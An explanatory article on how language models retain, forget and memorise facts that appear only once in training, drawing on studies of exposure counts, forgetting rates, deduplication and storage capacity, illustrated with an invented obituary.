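# How language models handle facts they saw only once in training

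## What it means for a model to have seen a fact once

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns most of its facts from its training text, which for current models runs to trillions of words. Some facts, such as the capital of France, appear there constantly. Far more appear only once or a few times, such as a birthday in a local obituary, who wrote a little-read paper, or a private person's address. Researchers want to know how much of such a fact a model retains, why it often gives a false answer, and whether anyone can extract the original text.

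### How a model learns from text

A program called a tokenizer cuts all text into tokens, the short strings that models work with. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits rarer words into several. For example, one tokenizer splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto" (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*).

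The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training the actual next token is known, and if the model gave it probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It averages over a batch of many passages and makes one update per batch. In the full-size experiments in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), a batch held 2,048 sequences, so a short passage supplied less than a two-thousandth of the signal behind its update. The procedure keeps no separate record of the passage,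 so whatever remains of it is in the changed parameters.

Pretraining, or training on raw text, produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Some developers add a stage in between. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected and partly machine-written text. A 300-token obituary would make up about one part in twenty billion of the pretraining data.

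### One obituary, three outcomes

For counting purposes, a fact has a subject, a relation and a value. In an example from *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025), the subject is the Boeing 747, the relation is "manufacturer" and the value is Boeing.

Suppose a retired school-bus driver named Wilma Tresk dies, and her town's weekly paper prints an obituary with the sentence "Wilma Tresk was born on 9 March 1931". No other text gives the date. If the obituary appears once in the training data, her date of birth is a singleton, a fact stated exactly once in that data. An exposure is one occasion when training updates the model on text that states the fact. The number of exposures often differs from the number of times the data states the fact, because training may use the same text more than once or not at all.

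The weakest effect an exposure can have is to lower the loss on the obituary. Suppose the update raises the probability that the model gives to 9 March after the words "Wilma Tresk was born on" from 1 in 365 to 1 in 100. The loss on the day and month falls by about 1.3. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure this drop, but a user who asks for the birthday will still almost always get a wrong date.

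Recall means answering correctly from the parameters alone, without search or supplied documents. To recall the date, the model has to give 9 March a higher probability than any other date when the question is worded differently from the newspaper's text.

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training text, such as an obituary, word for word or nearly so. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* illustrates it with The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. A 127-page exhibit in the case showed GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences. Getting a model to output training text in this way is called extraction.

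None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A model might be able to continue the obituary from its first line but not answer "When is Wilma Tresk's birthday?", or the reverse. A model can also answer correctly without having seen the fact. Christoph and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice facts and fitted a curve relating accuracy to the number of matching sentences in the training text. At zero matches, the curve still gives an accuracy of about 12%, which they attribute to educated guesses and to sentences that their search missed.

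Chang and colleagues designed their test to separate some of these effects. They wrote passages about fictional entities, added them to the pretraining data of a partly trained model, and then measured the probability that the model assigned to a target phrase. Depending on the probe, the phrase ended a sentence copied from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, or a statement that combined several sentences. In one condition, each passage appeared only once. Because the entities are invented, they could not have appeared earlier in training, so this is about the cleanest available way to ensure that a model has seen a fact only once. The probes measure probabilities, though, so a rise shows that the model retained something from the passage, but not whether it would give the right answer.

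### Why "once" is hard to establish

Outside such experiments, it is uncertain how many times a model saw a fact. Suppose the newspaper puts the obituary online. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages in successive snapshots, and the Olmo 3 developers used 104 of them. The same page can appear in many snapshots, and the funeral home or a genealogy site may carry its own copy. In an extreme case, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus.

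Developers therefore remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, they began with 38.7 billion web documents that had passed basic filtering, and 67% of these were exact copies. Near-copies made up 23% of the remainder, and the developers kept only the most recently crawled version from each cluster. They then cut out long repeated strings, which left 9.7 billion documents.

After deduplication, *Olmo 3* deliberately reintroduced some repetition. A classifier scored each page for quality, and the sampling rule allowed up to seven copies of the best pages. In one example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% never appear. Only about a third of the deduplicated web documents reached the final mix. So an obituary published once may appear in the training data seven times, once, or quite probably not at all.

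Training can also make several passes, called epochs, over the same data, so a singleton in a corpus used for six epochs gives six exposures. Later training stages may restate a fact in new words. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia, so a fact that Wikipedia mentions once can appear again in a question or answer. When a document repeats a fact, however, a string count can overstate the number of exposures. If the obituary gives the date in its headline, under the photograph and in the first paragraph, a string search finds three hits, but the model normally receives one update.

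It is also unclear what should count as a copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted synthetic sequences of 100 tokens into books and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters further on the result. They then measured how well the model's loss separated these sequences from similar ones that it had never met, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| What the training text contained | Score |
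|---|---|
| The sequence once | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.68 |

A near-copy thus acts as a partial repetition. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), text with a tenth of its content altered keeps 60 to 80% of the effect of an exact copy. In the Pile, a large open corpus, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected had at least one near-copy differing by four tokens or fewer. The 60 to 80% figure measures memory for wording. An obituary written from the same template as Wilma Tresk's can share most of its words but give a different birthday, so it reinforces the phrasing without exposing the model to her date of birth.

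Paraphrases raise the reverse problem, since they state the fact but may share no long string with the original. Translations do too, but they seem to help the model little. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models on 2,048 invented facts, each stated a controlled number of times in each language. They estimated how much one statement in the other language raised accuracy, as a percentage of the gain from one statement in the language of the question. The estimate was 0.9% for English and Arabic, 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. At the lowest figure, it would take more than a hundred Arabic statements to match the gain from one English statement. However, the smallest number of statements tested above zero was 20, and the estimate assumes a straight-line relation that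 holds only roughly, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single exposure in either language.

### Counting exposures in open and closed data

When developers publish their training corpus, anyone can at least count how often a string appears in it. The standard tool is a search engine described in *Infini-gram* (2024), which covers up to 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last, and calculates the count from their positions in the list.

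*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) explains how to interpret such counts. An exact count is a minimum, because the search misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a line break. A 140-word paragraph typically returns zero even when the corpus contains many copies of the book it comes from. A failed query looks the same as a true zero, so Nik Khah began every batch of queries with a sentence known to be present, from the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. The index for OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also leaves out a late training stage.

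*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word sequences in a model's answer that also occur in its training data, including the post-training data. The system searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. It finds only verbatim matches, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of the answer.

Counting strings still doesn't accurately count exposures to a fact. Wilma Tresk may also appear in a dozen sets of school-board minutes that don't give her birthday, so thirteen documents would mention her but only one would contain the fact. Counting only documents that contain both her name and her birthday, 9 March, helps, but it would still include the minutes of a meeting held on that date.

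Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a model had seen a fact by counting documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Counting mentions of the subject alone or the answer alone did not track accuracy on questions where the two occurred together fewer than five times. Counting documents that mention both still overstates how often the model saw the fact. In a hand check of 300 questions, with one matching document drawn for each, 33% of the documents held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. At that rate, three matching documents correspond to about one real exposure.

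Name searches also miss mentions that do not use the full name, such as "she" or "Mrs Tresk" in an obituary, or "the team" on a sports page. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, about 400 million in all. They then trained 12 models on the text and recorded which entities each training step contained. More than 97% of the passages their index returns concern the right entity, compared with as few as 27% for string searches. However, the corpus is less than a thousandth the size of OLMo-2's, and the index does not record which facts a passage states about an entity.

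The training data of closed models are secret, so researchers have to rely on proxies for how often a fact appeared. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from a much smaller open corpus. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) dropped any fact whose subject or answer had no Wikipedia page views in a year, which excludes nearly every private person. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which covers 38 models' recall of scholarly references, treats rarely cited works as the ones that were rare in training.

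An open corpus used as a stand-in for a model's training data is probably good enough to distinguish famous facts from obscure ones, but it is probably a poor guide to whether the model saw a fact once or five times. Kandpal and colleagues found that five open corpora rank trivia facts by frequency in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, but most of those facts had 100 to 100,000 supporting documents. When Nik Khah compared counts of 747 individual sentences from novels in two corpora, the correlation was only 0.15.

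### Why rare facts are so numerous

In ordinary text, the r-th most common word occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Names follow a similar pattern. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the OLMo-2 corpus and found 441 million for China and 6.8 million for Luxembourg.

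A little arithmetic shows what the pattern implies at the rare end. Let the commonest fact occur C times, so that the fact at rank r occurs C/r times, rounded down. Facts that occur exactly n times then occupy the ranks between C/(n+1) and C/n, and their share of all distinct facts is 1/(n(n+1)). Half of all facts occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. If C is a million, these singletons make up half of the distinct facts but under 4% of the statements in the text, since the common facts account for most of the repetition. (The second figure is the singleton rate, which matters for the theory of why models invent answers.)

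Real text follows the law only approximately, and a different exponent would change the shares. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also reports that the field has not agreed on where the long tail of rarely mentioned facts begins. Counting errors matter most for the rarest facts. Missing one paraphrase in a search hardly changes the figure for China, but it causes a fact stated twice to be counted as a singleton.

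## What a single exposure changes, and how the change fades

If about half of all distinct facts occur once, a model gets only one update to learn each of those facts. That update slightly raises the probability the model assigns to the text that states the fact. Later updates adjust the same parameters to fit other text, which shrinks the gain. If the fact appears again before the gain is gone, the new gain adds to what remains, and enough repetitions can make the fact the model's most likely answer. After a single exposure, how much of the gain remains at the end of training depends on how large it was, how quickly it fades and how much training follows.

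### How much one exposure adds

Chang and colleagues measured the gain and how it faded in OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. They took copies of the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions saved about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens into training, and resumed training on the original data with their invented passages mixed in. Forty passages appeared once, another forty appeared ten times word for word, 100 updates apart, and the other forty appeared ten times in different wordings.

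The gain takes some time to peak because the training program uses momentum: each step follows a running average of recent gradients, so a passage keeps affecting the parameters for dozens of updates. In this setup, its weight in the average falls by 10% per update, to about half a percent of its initial value after 50. Chang and colleagues recorded the highest log-probability the model gave the target phrase within those 50 updates and subtracted the log-probability just before the exposure. They call the difference "effectivity". Log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed, so effectivity is the fall in loss, about 1.3 in the earlier example of Wilma Tresk's birthday.

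The probability jumped after every exposure, even for passages that appeared only once. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for statements that combined several sentences. When a passage was repeated, the first exposure raised the probability most, and each later one raised it by a smaller, roughly constant amount.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. The gain was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even when the researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, at all three points tested. They suggest that long training improves factual knowledge mainly by exposing the model to more facts more often, not by making it better at learning a fact from one exposure.

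### How later training erodes the gain

To track forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the peak gain that was left after t further updates:

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak log-probability − log-probability before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it started. Plotted against the logarithm of t, it falls along a nearly straight line, so each tenfold increase in t removes the same amount:

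R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for sentences that had appeared ten times in identical form. At this rate, a gain loses a quarter of its peak value between the 10th and 100th updates and another quarter between the 100th and 1,000th, so forgetting is quick at first and then slows.

Extending the line to zero suggests that the gain disappears after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates, for that model and after about 40 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage. These estimates are rough because the researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 updates after the last exposure. The figure of 25,000 therefore extends the line more than fifteenfold, and the real curve might level off before it reaches zero. They also fitted the lines to passages that had appeared ten times, so the rate for a single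 exposure could differ.

Identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but in most comparisons those gains also faded faster, and by update 2,000 the two sets had reached similar levels. A model trained on paraphrases also did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models.

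Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 gave each passage a larger share of its update, and the immediate gain was bigger. But the gain faded faster, and the estimated point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Most of that difference arises because a smaller batch means more updates for the same amount of text. Measured in updates, the point of complete loss fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

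### A worked illustration

In this example, the forgetting rate and batch size come from the larger OLMo model, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose one exposure to the obituary raises the probability of 9 March from 1 in 365 to 1 in 100, and the gain then fades along the line described above.

| Updates since the peak | Other text read since then | Share of gain left | Probability of 9 March |
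|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 42 million tokens | 85% | 1 in 120 |
| 100 | 420 million tokens | 60% | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion tokens | 35% | 1 in 230 |
| 10,000 | 42 billion tokens | 10% | 1 in 320 |
| 25,000 | 105 billion tokens | 0% | 1 in 365 |

Suppose also that the model's most likely birthday for a stranger is 1 January, with a probability of 1 in 50. Then 9 March is never the most likely answer, even when its probability is highest.

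If the date recurs every 1,000 updates, and we assume that each gain adds to the others and fades independently, the total levels off after about 25 exposures. The probability of 9 March just before each new exposure is then about 6%, three times that of 1 January, so the model would answer correctly. If the date recurs only every 30,000 updates, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never learns the birthday, however long training lasts.

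Chang and colleagues define the "learnability threshold" as the longest interval between exposures that still allows gains to build up. They propose that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not test what the models wrote. They expect the threshold to vary from fact to fact, for instance with the number of related facts in the data.

For a singleton, the amount of training left after it appears matters more than any interval. At the latest OLMo checkpoint, where the learning rate was lower and forgetting slower, the gain for copied sentences was estimated to last about 390 billion tokens. That is less than 7% of a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's. If the estimate carried over to such a run, more than nine in ten singletons would lose their whole gain before pretraining ended. Larger models may retain more.

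### Copies, dilution and timing in complete training runs

Chang and colleagues observed short stretches of training, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, trained models from start to finish on data with known insertions. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. One version was ordinary web text, and the other was the same text with insertions, including book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, court records, chats, and benchmark questions with their answers.

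The researchers assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so the counts should be close to exact. The copies together made up 0.08% of the shorter run and 0.016% of the longer one. Because the assignment was random, a difference between items with one copy and items with none can't be due to some items being easier, as it could be in studies that count facts in ordinary corpora.

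Memorization increased with the number of copies of a text, but on nearly all the tests, the models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach a given level than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

This fits the account of gains that fade between exposures. The shorter run had 48,000 updates and the longer one 238,500, so 256 copies of a text were about 190 updates apart in the first and 930 in the second. A text that appears only once has no gap between copies, but dilution can still weaken the model's memory of it because more text follows. If the text is inserted at a random point, on average 50 billion tokens follow it in the shorter run and 250 billion in the longer one.

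To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. Seeing them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than seeing them throughout training. They also tested saved copies of the models on texts that appeared 256 times. Memorisation of these texts rose while they were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then declined.

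In the first-quarter model, 75 billion tokens followed the last insertion. Chang and colleagues estimate that complete loss takes between 13 billion and 52 billion tokens in the OLMo model of similar size, at its middle checkpoint, so the two experiments agree reasonably well. However, the Hubble runs don't isolate the effect of position, because their learning rate falls tenfold from its peak to the end of training. A late insertion is therefore followed by fewer and smaller updates.

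With the same data and the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one on every test, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Among models with about the same number of parameters, those with more layers memorised slightly more.

### How accuracy grows with repeated exposure

Gaber and colleagues plotted a learning curve for invented facts while preparing their study of translation. They trained 360-million-parameter models in one language at a time, varied how often each fact appeared, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training. Each fact came in 200 to 300 short documents, such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, which stated or implied it in different words.

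Accuracy was near chance for facts that never appeared and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing quickly up to about 300 and flattening near 1,000. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 exposures to 20 adds about as much accuracy as going from 100 to 200. Early exposures therefore add the most accuracy, but getting close to the maximum still takes many exposures.

These counts come from small models and short runs. The researchers' standard run at this size has 4,600 updates, so 1,000 exposures means one every four or five updates. In a run a thousand times as long, the same 1,000 exposures would be thousands of updates apart, and the Hubble results suggest that they would have much less effect. Repeated wording may also explain the flattening. With at most 300 documents per fact, 1,000 exposures must repeat each document several times, and a model probably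 learns less from repeated wording than from new wording.

### Memorised text and predictable text

Claims that a model has memorised a passage after one exposure usually rest on the model reproducing a long string that a search finds only once in the training data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) asked whether the model needed to have been trained on the passage at all. They counted a sequence as memorised if an open Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could continue it exactly for 32 tokens. Of the sequences that met this criterion, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples.

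The researchers then read the remaining 6% and sorted them by hand:

| Kind of text | Share of the rare sequences |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Text with a pattern to continue, such as a run of numbers | 17% |
| Combination of common patterns, with the rule given in the prompt | 8% |

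Some of these sequences were more common than they seemed, because the search had missed slightly different copies. The model could produce others without having read them, since a version saved before it trained on them already generated the same text. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation of a passage seen once is probably an illusion.

The same caution applies to obituaries. Many contain a sentence like "She is survived by her husband and two daughters", so a model that completes one correctly may not have seen that obituary in training. The birthday is better evidence, because it can't be inferred from the rest of the text.

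Truly memorised singletons might be hard to find, so Huang and colleagues also tested for them directly. They took 16 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the model's training data was collected. They put each passage into one batch, trained for 200 updates, and measured the longest stretch the model could reproduce. Larger batches gave shorter stretches. With 128 sequences per batch, the larger of the two models tested reached about 12 tokens at its peak, well short of 32. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, which removes nearly all predictable structure, the longest stretch was about 5 tokens at every batch size. Some of the 12 tokens were therefore probably predictable without memorisation.

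Normal pretraining of these models uses 1,024 sequences per batch, which would weaken the effect further. The test also started with a fresh optimizer, which the researchers note gives the first few batches an unusually large influence. If anything, the experiment made memorisation easier than it is in normal pretraining. It does not show what happens in today's much larger models, because the gain from one exposure increases with model size.

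When Huang and colleagues repeated passages 20 or 40 times, models from later in pretraining reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones. Chang and colleagues found that the gain per exposure in OLMo did not grow with training. These results can both be true because a better-trained model already gives ordinary sentences a higher probability, so the same gain makes more of their tokens likelier than the alternatives. This helps with formulaic prose and much less with an arbitrary date.

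### What each measure detects after one exposure

Whether one exposure has a visible effect depends on the test. The Hubble insertions included three benchmarks. On PopQA, the model has to write answers to trivia questions. On HellaSwag and PIQA, it is given several continuations or solutions, and the researchers count the one with the lowest loss as its choice. For passages, they compared the loss on inserted and uninserted text. They also gave the model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly.

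Two other studies tested single exposures. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models pretrained on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied models that forecast series of numbers. One of these, Chronos, turns the numbers into tokens and learns to predict them as a language model predicts text. The researchers added 576-day rainfall records to the training data a known number of times, continued training, and checked whether the models' fit to these records improved more than their fit to records left out.

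| Measure | Study | Fewest exposures with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a phrase soon after the exposure | Chang and colleagues | 1 |
| Average loss on a whole benchmark | *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* | 1 |
| Accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA | Wei and colleagues | 1 |
| Loss on Wikipedia passages | Wei and colleagues | 4 |
| Preference for the inserted sentence over a paraphrase | Wei and colleagues | 4 |
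| Exact continuation of Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens | Wei and colleagues | 16 |
| Fit to rainfall records, in the two fastest-learning models | Yang and colleagues | 8 to 10 |

One copy of the MATH test set brought the loss below what a fitted curve predicts for a model with unlimited size and unlimited uncontaminated data. Scores on the models' written answers improved sharply only at around 100 copies. The loss figure may overstate memory of individual problems, because a copy of the whole benchmark also exposes the model to many problems in the same style. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect with their biographies, where models trained on some of them gave a higher probability even to those they had never seen.

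The Hubble models' benchmark gains are better evidence that the models retained particular items, since training on some questions brought little or no improvement on the rest. But these gains come from the models trained on 100 billion tokens, where far less text follows a single copy than in a commercial run. The test questions also repeated the wording of the inserted text, so the gains don't show that a model could answer the same question if it were reworded.

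Yang and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in the two models they tested after one exposure, but the test was weak. It used ten rainfall records per model, and counted a record as memorised if the model's fit to it improved more than it did for 95% of the records left out. One of the ten passed in the larger Chronos model, and none in TimesFM, a forecasting model from another family. With so few records, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends to 45% for Chronos and 31% for TimesFM. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items with one copy and as many with none, enough to detect a small average effect. Rainfall is also a poor stand-in for sentences about people, so the null result is weak evidence about language models.

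A small increase in the probability a model gives to right answers can raise its average accuracy without making most of its answers reliable. On a multiple-choice question, the increase changes the outcome only if the right answer was already close to being the model's top choice, which will be true of some questions in a set of 1,000. A stranger's birthday is one of hundreds of possible dates, and the name gives no clue to which, so it is among the facts that a single exposure is least likely to make the model's top choice.

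## Why rare facts lose out in storage

A model may fail to store a little-known person's birthday because it lacks the capacity for so many arbitrary dates, or because it has the capacity but needs more than one exposure to learn the date. Measurements of how much a model can store help distinguish these explanations.

### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Identifying one of 2^b equally likely options takes b bits, so a date drawn at random from 365 carries log₂(365), or about 8.5 bits. If training raises the probability of the right date from 1/365 to p, the model has stored log₂(365p) bits about it. In the earlier example of Wilma Tresk, the rise to 1 in 100 amounts to about 1.9 bits. Adding up these gains over all facts and dividing by the number of parameters gives a capacity in bits per parameter.

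In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote biographies of invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Each person's attributes contained about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million people, rewording each biography every time it appeared. They measured the loss only on names and attributes, so predicting stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from" did not count.

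Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on data that contained no language. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string carried exactly 704 bits and no token helped to predict another. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode a string with the trained model's help, and counted the reduction from 704 bits as memorised. As they added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off.

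In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the value), and chose the objects at random. They searched for the smallest model that could learn a whole set of facts without error.

| Study | What the models stored | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 | about 1 |
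| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, sets of 1,560 or more | up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | about 1,000 or more | about 3.6 |

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes mostly from the training material. A model trained on random strings has no grammar or sentence templates to learn, and every bit it stores counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies also uses parameters to store the wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li left out of their count. Longer training seems to explain little of the gap, since Basareh and colleagues gave each triple up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and got nearly the same figure. The constant is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random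 labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. For facts about people, 2 bits per parameter is the most relevant estimate.

In both of the larger studies, models stored less when they had too few exposures to each item. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell by half between 1,000 exposures and 100, and by a further factor of about 1.3 in models built like Llama or Mistral. Morris and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so a larger set of strings meant fewer exposures to each. With 8 million strings and about 250 exposures to each, one model stored little more than half of what it stored from smaller sets. Neither study measured how much a model stores from facts it sees once, and two data points are too few to extrapolate to a single exposure.

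### Room for a billion birthdays

A billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each come to 8.5 billion bits, which would fit in about 4.3 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter, the lower rate for facts seen 100 times in training, they would need 8.5 billion parameters.

This total leaves out the names of the people the dates belong to, which a model must also store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this takes about log₂(N₀/N) bits per person, where N is the number of people in the data and N₀ is the number of possible names. If a billion people had names drawn from a trillion possibilities, each name would add about 10 bits, and the total would rise to roughly 9 billion parameters. That is still far fewer than the 1.6 trillion parameters of the largest open-weight model in Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

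Larger collections of facts need much larger models, but not impossibly large ones. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about one trillion parameters to memorise all of the roughly 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, with 100 passes over the data. They found that capacity kept growing until about 1,000 passes, so longer training should reduce the number of parameters needed.

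Lack of room therefore can't explain why a large model doesn't know one particular birthday, or even a billion of them. But a model can't store everything it reads. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token. Divided equally, that leaves about half a bit for a 300-token obituary, and the birthday alone takes 8.5 bits. Repetitive or predictable text, which makes up much of the training data, takes little storage, but the model still has to leave out most of the arbitrary detail.

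### Repetition when room is plentiful

Hron, Culp and colleagues tested models with far more capacity than they needed to store their facts in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). The training data came from a knowledge graph, a database of subject-relation-object triples. Each fact appeared once, so each pass over the data gave one exposure. The researchers trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters for 1 to 200 passes, then supplied a subject and relation and checked whether the model's answer matched any object listed for that pair.

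It took 20 or more passes to bring errors on the training facts close to the minimum for a given model size. Triples were only about 13 tokens long, and the smallest dataset held about 6.5 million of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model had room for nearly 500 bits per triple, so a lack of room is very unlikely to explain why it needed repetition on that dataset.

The largest and longest-trained model still answered about 5% of questions incorrectly on facts it had seen up to 200 times. These errors came partly from sampling, which sometimes selects one of the model's less likely answers. When the model always gave its most likely answer, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but it then listed fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as those about a paper's authors.

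Models of the same size made more errors when trained on ten times as many triples. The largest model then had only about 50 bits per triple, so limited capacity may have started to cause errors. The error rate on facts outside the training data never fell below 50%, and it eventually rose with extra training passes.

Hron and colleagues needed tens of passes while Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures, possibly because Hron and colleagues' models had more spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li were trying to fill their models completely, and Basareh and colleagues observed that learning slows dramatically as a model approaches the smallest size that can hold its data. A model with more spare capacity probably needs fewer exposures per fact. But the exposures in Hron and colleagues' smallest knowledge-graph dataset were also only about 80 million tokens apart, so the model had little time to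 forget what it gained from each one.

### Rare facts among other data

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept 100 exposures for each "useful" biography but filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with "junk" biographies, drawn from a further 100 million invented people. Each of these people appeared only about once, or not at all, and the models learned almost nothing about them.

The junk also cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20, even though the number of exposures to them hadn't changed. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. The loss disappeared when the junk, which made up seven-eighths of the text, was replaced with repeated biographies of just 1,000 people. The volume of other text was the same in both cases, so the loss must have come from the constant supply of new facts in the junk.

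Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a web address such as wikipedia.org before each article. The marker gave the useful facts no extra exposures and the model no extra parameters, so a shortage of either can't by itself explain the original loss.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the training tokens. When that share was 20%, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people, even after 512 billion training tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 48 bits per person, the attributes would have taken up only about a tenth of the model's capacity. Accuracy began to climb when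 biographies made up more than 30% of the text.

Removing some of the facts also helped. A model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy on facts about 1.28 million people when their biographies made up a small enough share of the training data to preserve its general ability. Gu and colleagues then discarded 44% of the people and used the freed tokens to show the remaining biographies more often. Accuracy rose to 40%, still measured over all 1.28 million people. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was near zero.

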